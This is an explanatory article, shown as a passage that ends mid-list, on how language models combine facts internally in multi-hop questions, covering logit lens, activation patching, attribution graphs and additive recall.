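# How language models combine information from several sources internally: what mechanistic studies show

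## What it means for a model to combine information, and how researchers look inside

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a capable model continues with "Austin" without first writing "Texas". The prompt doesn't state that Dallas is in Texas or that Austin is the capital of Texas. The model must therefore either combine these two facts internally or reach "Austin" another way, perhaps because Dallas, capitals and Austin so often appeared together in its training text. Researchers study the model's internal activity to find out which happens.

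Researchers call this a two-hop question and write it as a chain, e1 –r1→ e2 –r2→ e3. Here e1 is Dallas, r1 is the relation "is in the state of", e2 is Texas, r2 is "has as its capital" and e3 is Austin. The unstated middle term, e2, is the bridge entity. An n-hop question has n such links. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write the same structure as g(f(x)), where f would take a city to its state and g a state to its capital. The notation describes only the question, since a model can give the right value of g(f(x)) without ever computing f(x). Answering without writing any intermediate step is silent reasoning, which Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Opening the Black Box*, call implicit reasoning. Their term for chain of thought, in which the model writes out the steps before the answer, is explicit reasoning.

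Interest in how models combine information goes back to a behavioural finding. In 2022 Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the models often answered two single-hop questions correctly but failed the two-hop question built from them. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those whose single-hop questions it answers correctly. The share it gets right, when it writes no steps, is called latent composability. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap again on later models, using four tasks that ranged from giving the birth year of a book's author to giving the Spanish for a word's antonym. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. OpenAI's o4-mini,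 which could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which answered directly. Newer systems have since overtaken all of these models, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

Safety evaluators and ordinary users both judge a model by the steps it writes. If a model can combine facts without writing anything, some of the work behind an answer may not appear in its chain of thought, so a harmless-looking chain is weaker evidence of how the model produced the answer.

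### Four kinds of combination

The Dallas question requires a chain of remembered facts, with each lookup starting from the result of the previous one. So does the question of when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born, which requires recalling first that John Boyne wrote the book and then that he was born in 1971.

A model can produce some answers by adding up independent recalls, without chaining one to the next. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", one part of the model might raise the scores of all well-known cities, whatever the subject, while another raises the scores of everything connected with the tower, such as Paris, France, iron and tourists. Paris gets the highest total because both parts raise its score, although neither singles it out. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found components of the first kind, which they call relation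 heads. Changing the subject barely changes which words such a head raises. This would explain why a model's top guesses include wrong answers of the right kind, such as other cities, though preliminary results suggested that the heads of larger models depend more on the subject.

A prompt can also supply all the facts itself: "The red box holds the cup and the blue box holds the key. The key is in the". The model can't know from training where this key is, so it has to keep track of which object is in which box, which researchers call binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes one way of doing this. The model tags "key" with a pointer to the blue box. When the prompt mentions the key again, the model moves the pointer to the end of the prompt and follows it to the answer.

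In the remaining case, the model combines a fact stated in the prompt with one stored in its memory. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, use the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". To answer "Real Madrid", the model needs both the year in the prompt and its memory of Ronaldo's career. If the year is changed to 2020, the answer is "Juventus".

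These labels classify questions, and a model may not use the method a label suggests. It could also answer the Dallas question by addition, if one component promoted state capitals and another promoted anything related to Texas. Either method would give the right answer, so researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to tell which one it used.

### One pass through the layers

Nearly all the models in these studies are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early work, has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

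Every token position keeps one running vector from the bottom of the stack to the top. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel: each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. If x(i, ℓ) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, then

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ),

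where a is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m that of its MLP. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head gives a weight to each position up to and including its own, and uses those weights to copy transformed information from these positions into its own. The heads in a layer work independently, and the model adds their outputs together. An MLP layer processes each position separately. Its first matrix responds to patterns in the vector and its second writes out content associated with those patterns, so many researchers think of the layer as a memory in which a name is the key and facts about the name are the value. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to give every token in the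 vocabulary a score, or logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities.

For each new token, the model runs through its layers once, in order, which limits the reasoning it can do without writing out intermediate steps. Suppose it derives "Texas" only by layer 30, but the weights that connect Texas with Austin are in layer 20. Layer 20 has already run, so it cannot use the result. Layer 20 at a later position cannot use it either, because its heads read only the output of layer 19 at other positions. If the model writes "Texas", however, the word becomes part of the input and enters again at the first layer.

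### Reading a vector and testing whether it matters

Some tools try to read an intermediate vector. The oldest in this literature is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes the output step that the model normally applies to the last layer's vector and applies it to an earlier layer's vector, as though the model had to answer at that layer. The earliest layers often give nonsense, later layers give words of roughly the right sort, and still later layers give a fair guess. When GPT-2 had to continue "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and the correct "oregressive" appeared only in later layers. A newer, related tool, the Jacobian lens, uses a separate linear map for each layer.

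The lens misses some of the information a model holds. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the model correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in a sentence, yet at the final position the word showed up only in the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word all along, so nostalgebraist warned that the method gives a partial view.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model itself to help describe what a vector carries. The researcher takes a vector from a chosen position and layer in one prompt and inserts it at a chosen position and layer in a second prompt, which is worded to elicit a description. The second prompt might list several names, each with a short explanation, and end in a placeholder that the inserted vector replaces. If a vector from the Dallas prompt makes the model write about Texas, the vector carried some information about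 Texas. The logit lens is a special case in which the vector goes directly to the output step instead of into a second prompt.

Both tools show that information can be decoded from the model's internals, but not whether the model uses it.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene in its computation. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another run and checks whether the answer changes. Niwa and colleagues ran prompts like the Ronaldo example with two different years, then took the vector at the last token of the player's name from one run and put it into the other. The score rose for the answer matching the borrowed year, fell for the answer matching the stated year, and hardly changed for answers matching other years. This is good evidence that the vector for the name already contained information about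 the year and that later layers used it. Ablation is a coarser method that removes a component's contribution, or blocks a head from attending to some position, and measures how much performance drops. A large drop shows that the component mattered, but a small one is harder to interpret because another part of the network may have taken over.

### How a model recalls a single fact

Knowing how a model finds a single fact makes it easier to understand how it joins two. The standard account of how models find facts dates from 2022 and 2023, and most work on combination still uses its terms.

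Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should produce "Seattle", and ran each one in three versions:

- a clean run, in which they recorded every internal vector;
- a corrupted run, with random noise in the vectors for "Space Needle", which damaged the answer;
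- a restored run, with the same noise but with one vector set back to its clean value.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered an average of 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name. To test this further, they built ROME, an editing method that can make the model place the Space Needle in Paris by altering one MLP matrix.

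In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues then traced the fact from there to the output in GPT-2 and in GPT-J, a model four times the size of GPT-2. They describe three steps, using the example "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

The model first enriches the subject by adding related information in the early MLP layers. At the last token of "Beats Music", these layers add a lot of it, regardless of what the rest of the prompt is about. Geva and colleagues used the model's output step to turn the vectors at such positions into word scores, then compared the top 50 words with words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The overlap rose to nearly half. Cancelling ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced the overlap by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less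 than 30%.

Second, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position. The evidence comes from attention knockout, in which researchers block one position from attending to another over a band of layers. Blocking the last position's attention to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject also lowered the probability, but in later layers.

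Third, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute. The last position now holds something like a query, which the heads use to retrieve "Apple" from the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject in these layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention layer wrote an update whose top word was the final answer. That word ranked only about thousandth on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads did more than copy a finished answer.

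This account poses a problem for two-hop questions, because enrichment happens in the lower layers and extraction in the upper layers. If the model extracts "Texas" in the upper layers, it has already passed the layers that would normally enrich Texas with facts such as its capital.

### What later work changed

Later studies have supported the general outline but complicated most of the details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models followed the older pattern, but in models built on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs. The study used only 100 facts per model, and one of its tests gave the opposite result until the researchers switched to a more thorough form of ablation. Even so, claims about where language models keep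 facts now need to specify the model.

The evidence from editing has also weakened. ROME can make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, but *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that such edits carry over poorly to synonyms and to the same fact stated in reverse. It concludes that the method changes an association between particular tokens rather than knowledge. This seriously limits what the edits can show about combining information, since a fact that holds for only one wording is of little use in multi-step reasoning.

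Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) challenge the idea that a fact has a particular place in a model in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the vector for the person's name at a given layer, fed it to every layer above, and looked for the lowest layer at which the model still answered "German". On average, that was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They then tested which of the layers below that point the model could do without, by feeding a layer the vectors of another person, such as Bill Gates, and letting the real vector skip it. If the model still gave the right answer, it didn't need that layer.

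The remaining path ran through several layers and was about six steps long in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial vector. It skipped at least one layer in a third of Llama's cases and over three quarters of Qwen's. For roughly 80% of facts, the researchers also found a second path, longer and deeper, that gave the same answer. They could not establish whether a model ever uses these deeper paths when nobody is interfering with it, and the paths may be leftovers of training. Even so, they matter for two-hop questions because they show that some facts can be retrieved from layers well above the usual ones. The study also suggests that failing to decode an entity is weak evidence that the model didn't use it, since Patchscopes could recover the person's full name along only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, although the model went on to answer correctly.

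Niwa and colleagues extended the account to facts that change with time. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the year entered recall at two places. Blocking the subject from attending to the year impaired recall when done in the early to middle layers, and blocking the last position from attending to it impaired recall when done from the middle layers upward. So the year shapes what the model retrieves about a subject such as Ronaldo and also acts directly on the choice of answer, with upper MLP layers turning the signal into a preference for one club. The two contributions add together, and most queries use both. The year's effect on the subject is mostly specific to that subject, since an average year shift estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of it. The experiments cover only English prompts that put the year first, and only facts that the models already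 got right for at least two years with different answers.

### Attribution graphs

To use patching and ablation, researchers have to guess where to look. With attribution graphs, they try to map the influences behind one answer without such a guess. But a single neuron in a language model usually responds to a mix of unrelated things, so a map made of neurons would be unreadable.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, at the AI company Anthropic, dealt with this by training a substitute for the MLP layers, a transcoder. A transcoder receives what an MLP receives and learns to reproduce the MLP's output, but it does so through a very large set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as "in an acronym". In the cross-layer version that the Anthropic team used, a feature reads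 the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of layer ℓ is then

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(ℓ′→ℓ) · f(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ,

where f(ℓ′) lists the feature activations at layer ℓ′ and W(ℓ′→ℓ) translates them into a contribution to layer ℓ. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active together.

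Replacing the model's MLPs with the transcoder produces a simplified copy called the replacement model. On its own, the best copy of an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. With these corrections, the copy's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly.

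Fixing the attention patterns also makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. This influence equals the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the influences on a feature sum to its input. These influences are the edges of the attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. In their worked example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which meet at the answer.

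The tools are no longer confined to one company. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released open software and used it to train a cross-layer transcoder for a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

A copy that matches the original model's output exactly may still work differently inside. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model, and the effects mostly agreed with the graphs. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, though, a graph shows what moved from one position to another but not why the heads attended there. This omission matters because, according to Geva and colleagues, attention picks out the one attribute the prompt asks for, and Niwa and colleagues found that changing the relation changes which heads read from the subject. An attribution graph can therefore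 show "Texas" feeding into "Austin" but omit part of how the word "capital" directed the model to "Austin".

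## The view that a model finds the intermediate fact and then uses it

The simplest account is that the model answers the Dallas question in two steps. It first computes the bridge entity, Texas, and writes it to the residual stream. Later components then read Texas from the stream, together with the request for a capital, and retrieve Austin. Pan and colleagues liken this to a chain of thought spread across the model's layers.

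One argument for this view is that chaining facts requires less storage. Suppose a model stores which of the 50 states each of 1,000 American cities is in, along with ten facts about each state, such as its capital and its governor. That takes 1,000 links from cities to states and 500 facts about the states. Linking each city directly to the ten facts about its state would take 10,000 associations. Training rewards a model for predicting as much text as it can with a fixed number of parameters, so it should favour chaining.

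Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) note in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that if a model infers complex facts from simple ones, a correction to one simple fact can spread to everything that depends on it. For example, if Texas moved its capital to Houston, a single edit could fix the model's answers about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, El Paso or any other Texan city. If the model had stored those answers separately, each would need its own edit.

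On this view, models also need little beyond the mechanism they already use to recall single facts. As described in the last section, a model gathers information about a subject while it processes the end of the subject's name. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the description of the singer ends at "Superstition". If the model forms a vector there that resembles the one it would form for "Stevie Wonder", it can then recall his mother the same way it recalls a single fact.

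### What the view predicts

If the view is right, the bridge entity should be present inside the model while it processes the question, and should form before the answer does. The model should also use the bridge, so strengthening or weakening it should affect the answer, and swapping it for another entity should change the answer to match.

The rival accounts don't require the model to find an intermediate fact and then use it. A model that has memorised Austin as the answer for Dallas can give that answer without activating Texas. A model that adds separate recalls together may well activate Texas, because Dallas brings up many Texan things, but it can produce the answer without doing so first. Finding Texas in the model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it, since the early layers might add Texas to the representation of "Dallas" even in a question about the city's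 airport.

The order in which the bridge and the answer appear can distinguish the accounts more sharply. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the logit lens to a model at several stages of training. While the model was still memorising, the answer became likely before the bridge clearly formed. Once the model began to generalise, the bridge formed by layer 5 and the answer's probability started to rise at layer 6. Order may be a less reliable sign in large pretrained models, since *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that they can recall a later hop at shallower layers than this sequence suggests.

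The most demanding test is to ask the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replace its internal representation of Texas with that of California. If the model looks up the capital of whatever state it has found, it should answer Sacramento, which would otherwise be a strange answer to a question about Dallas.

### Testing each hop separately

Yang and colleagues ran the founding test of this view on LLaMA-2, Meta's family of open models, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build 45,595 two-hop questions of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer". For each question, they tested whether an indirect mention of the bridge entity makes the model recall it internally, and whether stronger recall makes the model better at using what it knows about that entity.

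To measure recall, they applied the logit lens at the last token of the description, "the singer of 'Superstition'", and recorded the log probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name:

EntRec(ℓ) = log p(ℓ)[first token of e2],

where p(ℓ) is the set of word probabilities that the lens gives at layer ℓ. A single score means little, so they compared it with the score for an altered prompt. One alteration changed the song to "Thriller", which Wonder didn't sing. Another kept the song but changed the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the description made no difference, the original prompt would score higher about half the time.

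For the second hop, the researchers compared the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the two sets of next-word probabilities, the consistency between them is

Consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂).

Here H is cross-entropy, which is low when both sets put their weight on the same few words. An advantage of this measure is that it doesn't need a correct answer, so it still works when the model is wrong about who Wonder's mother is. The researchers then moved the vector x at the end of the description a tiny distance in the direction that most increases recall,

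x → x + α∇EntRec(x),

and checked whether consistency went up, meaning that its derivative at α = 0 was positive. In a model with random weights this happened half the time, as expected.

The table gives the share of questions that passed each test, at the layer where the share was highest.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song or other entity changed | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
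| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

The first hop strengthens with model size, but the second doesn't. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Press and colleagues found that larger models were no better at closing the compositionality gap. Of the two tests of the first hop, the one that changes only the relation is stricter because it keeps the song the same, and "Superstition" probably leads a model to recall Stevie Wonder whatever the prompt asks about it. Results on this test were clearly weaker in the smaller models.

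The researchers also counted how often both hops succeeded on the same question, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. In the 7B model, this share peaked at 46% when they changed the entity and 38% when they changed the relation. The peak for relation changes rose to 43% in the 70B model, but the peak for entity changes showed no such trend. The combined figures for the 7B model add little to the separate success rates, because they are very close to the 45% (0.71 × 0.64) and 40% (0.63 × 0.64) expected if the two hops succeeded independently.

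The results varied widely by question type. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types (23%) passed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence of both hops. Questions about the national anthem of an indirectly described country passed it in all three models, with either alteration. The threshold for the combined measure was 64% (80% for one hop multiplied by 80% for the other), although the paper's abstract describes the pathway as used in more than 80% of prompts for certain types.

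Yang and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because they looked for the pathway at one position and one layer at a time, and a model could spread the work across several positions or layers. But their tests count any increase, however small, and they looked for a pathway whether or not it decides the answer. The study gives good evidence that the pathway exists for some kinds of question, but it doesn't show how often the pathway produces the answer.

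Later work on another model suggests why the second hop may be the weak one. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) uses 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B knows about who wrote a given work. At the end of "[title] was written by", the logit lens put the writer's name among the top ten words for 78% of them. In "The person who wrote [title] died in", at the position where the bridge should form, it did so for at most 0.1% at any layer from 8 to 26. This is compatible with the LLaMA-2 results, since a name can become more likely and still rank far from the top. When the researchers replaced the vector at that position with the one the model forms on reading the writer's name, two-hop accuracy rose from 27% to 39%. The later layers could evidently use the bridge in the form that the name produces. The description often seems to produce a different form, and no simple conversion between the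 two worked. A linear map fitted on half of the writers didn't help with the other half.

The LLaMA-2 results are also old. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests newer models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without writing out any steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. So reasoning without written steps has improved, though some of the correct answers could come from memory. To guard against this, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

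### The Dallas graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. They used a transcoder with 30 million features to draw an attribution graph for this answer, then grouped features with related meanings by hand.

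Three groups respond to the words "Dallas", "state" and "capital" in the prompt. The "capital" group includes features for the general idea of a capital, one of which also responds to a question in Chinese about the capital of Guangdong province. A fourth group, "Texas", consists of features for various Texan contexts, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. The other two groups mainly affect the output. "Say a capital" raises the scores of capital cities in general, while "Say Austin" raises the score of "Austin" and includes a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas.

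The graph connects these groups as follows:

- "Dallas", with some help from "state", activates "Texas".
- "Capital" activates "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the score of Austin, partly directly and partly by activating "say Austin".
- "Dallas" also activates "say Austin" directly, without going through "Texas".

The last connection is a shortcut that a model could learn from seeing the two cities mentioned together. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses the shortcut at the same time to reach the same answer, so a model can combine reasoning and recall on a single prompt.

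The researchers then tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model, setting each feature to minus two times its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". The model's top answers were still state capitals, but the wrong ones, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. The model thus identifies the place in question separately from what is being asked about it, and combines the two late.

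### Replacing Texas

To test whether the answer depends on Texas, the researchers ran similar prompts about other cities and identified the features that stood for the state, province, country or empire. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the features from another prompt instead. The last column of the table gives the strength of the substituted features relative to their normal activation.

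| Texas replaced by | City in the source prompt | New top answer | Probability | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | Sacramento | 97% | 2× |
| Georgia | Savannah | Atlanta | 78% | 2× |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | Victoria | 92% | 8× |
| China | Shanghai | Beijing | 66% | 8× |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | Constantinople | 93% | 8× |

All five answers followed the new place. It's hard to see how a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could produce Constantinople. The researchers also left the "Dallas" features unchanged, so the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" wasn't strong enough to preserve the original answer. The experiment doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes, because setting "Texas" to a negative value may itself make Austin less likely.

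The three swaps involving places other than US states needed four times the strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into a process that normally works with states. Activations that strong are far outside the model's normal range, so these swaps are weaker evidence of what it ordinarily does.

The swaps don't show how the second step works. The model could find the intermediate fact first and then combine it with the request by addition, with "Texas" and "say a capital" each raising the score of "Austin".

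The researchers report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Their intervention technique also forces some of the internal effects to agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. The Dallas example is best read as proof that two-step reasoning can happen in a capable model, and it doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

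### The same circuit in other models

Other groups have found much the same structure. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by five organisations, describes a graph for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. The graph runs from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and also has direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced influences between individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without using a transcoder. They found 257 neurons that mattered for the Dallas answer and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Claude. This match is less convincing than the interventions that followed, because they chose the 23 by hand and already knew the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name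 other states' capitals. Changing the strength of the other groups also changed the top answer, except for the "state" group.

Arora and colleagues varied the strength of one neuron in the "say a capital" group on 50 questions about state capitals. In most of them, disrupting the second step in this way could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, which is the bridge entity.

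Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried swaps on a much larger scale in Gemma-2 2B. They grouped the features automatically with a set of rules, then attempted all 2,450 swaps from one US state to another. The model gave the new state's capital in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% when they swapped random features from the same layers. The success rate was 77.8% for authors identified by one of their characters, 41.7% for company founders identified by a product and 18.9% for painters identified by a painting.

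These rates don't cleanly test the intermediate step. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for the city, the state and the capital, and counted a success if any of them worked. Some combinations included features for the answer itself, and strengthening features that promote "Sacramento" could produce that answer without involving the features for California. The five swaps in Claude are a smaller sample but isolate the intermediate step better.

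Researchers have begun to use other tools for the same purpose. In its summary of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic reports that patterns visible through the Jacobian lens also play a causal role in silent reasoning. The original Dallas graph held attention fixed, so the research group OpenMOSS has redrawn it with attention included. The new version is on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs.

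### Keeping the intermediate out of the answer

A model that activates "Texas" on its way to "Austin" must avoid answering "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues found a possible mechanism in arithmetic, where Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features respond to expressions that multiply a sum by something, and these help to activate a feature for "9 as an intermediate step" and the features that look up 3 × 9. The intermediate-step feature lowers the score of 9 as an answer, but this effect was weak in the graph, and the researchers weren't sure that it matters in the model itself.

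Pan and colleagues describe research on two-hop errors in which the model recalled the bridge entity so strongly that it outweighed the correct answer. On this view, a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the first hop failed.

### Many symptoms, one diagnosis

In the Dallas question, the intermediate fact is a state, which follows from a single city. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a medical example in the same paper, where the intermediate fact depends on several clues at once. The prompt describes a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The prompt then asks which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude 3.5 Haiku's top answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine.

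Both symptoms that the model suggested are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, yet the model activated features that normally respond most strongly to that word. In the attribution graph, features for the patient's condition and symptoms feed into these preeclampsia features. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure, while the pain, headache and liver results contribute less. The preeclampsia features then activate features for the condition's other symptoms, including the two that the model suggested. The model also activated features for a competing explanation, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

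When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the unstated diagnosis, the features for other symptoms of preeclampsia became much less active, and most fell to zero. The features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, the model's second choice, hardly changed. The model now suggested asking about decreased appetite, which is common in such disorders, and then explained that the patient might have an inflamed gallbladder.

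This case extends the idea of a bridge entity, because no single fact in the prompt is enough to identify preeclampsia. Many pregnant women and many people with high blood pressure don't have it. The model has to add up evidence of unequal weight to reach this intermediate diagnosis before it chains from the diagnosis to the next question.

The symptoms here are textbook ones, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against trusting models' medical answers on this basis. Their other examples are less clear-cut. For a woman with a sudden severe headache, the graph runs fairly clearly from the headache through bleeding around the brain to a question about neck stiffness. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model asked about chest pain. Breathlessness and swollen ankles activated features for heart failure. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow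 to the heart, also promoted "chest", but they received only weak input from any symptom in the prompt. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or asked about chest pain because acute coronary syndrome is so dangerous.

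## The view that separate recalls are added together

In the Dallas graph, the features for "Texas" and "say a capital" each raised the score of "Austin". On another account of how models combine information, this kind of addition is central. Several parts of the model each raise the scores of answers that are right in one respect, and the model gives the word with the highest total, so no single step has to hold the combined result.

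### How the scores add up

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector at the last position is the sum of the vector the model started with and everything the attention heads and MLPs added there. If c₁, c₂ and so on are these pieces, and u(w) is the part of the output matrix that belongs to word w, then, leaving constants aside,

logit(w) = (1/σ) Σ u(w) · c(j), summed over all pieces j.

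Here σ is a scaling factor that normalises the vector before the output step. It depends on the whole vector, so changing one piece slightly rescales the others. On a given prompt, however, σ is the same for every word, so it can't affect their ranking. Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution to the score of w. Researchers call the calculation of these terms direct logit attribution.

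Suppose a model has to complete "The Colosseum is in the country of". Subject-driven components raise the scores of all words connected with the Colosseum, and relation-driven components raise the scores of all countries.

| Word | Subject-driven score | Relation-driven score | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4% |
| gladiators | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| Italy | 4 | 4 | 8 | 88% |
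| Spain | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4% |
| Japan | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2% |

The subject-driven components give the highest score to Rome, and the relation-driven ones give it to Spain. If these five words were the only ones available, either set of components alone would give Italy a probability of only 21%. Together they give it 88%, because the model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, so adding scores multiplies their effects. A word with moderate support from both sets therefore ends up much more probable than a word with slightly stronger support from only one.

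Every transformer's output is a sum in this sense, even when the model first identifies Texas and then retrieves its capital, so the formula isn't evidence for the additive account. Testing that account requires checking whether the components compute their contributions independently or whether some use the results of others.

### Four kinds of component

The idea comes from *Summing Up the Facts*, which mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The paper defines a model as answering additively if it meets three conditions. First, several components independently and directly raise the right answer's score relative to the average word. Second, these components favour noticeably different sets of words, which rules out cases where two identical components merely make the model more confident. Third, their contributions reinforce one another on the right answer,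 even if no single component scores it highest.

The researchers illustrate this with a model that must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The model could memorise the multiples of 6, or it could combine two circuits. One would add 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, and the other would add 1 if it is divisible by 3. If "false" always scores 1.5, "true" scores higher only when both circuits respond, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

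To sort the attention heads in Pythia, they used the fact that a head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it reads from. They could therefore calculate how much of a head's support for "Italy" came from the word "Colosseum" and how much from "country". They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed on average more than ten times as much as the relation's, and a relation head if the reverse was true. They found four kinds of contribution:

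- Subject heads extract a certain kind of attribute whatever the prompt asks. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", such a head still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads promote many words of the requested kind. Patching the most important ones didn't reduce performance on average, which suggests that they hardly depend on the subject.
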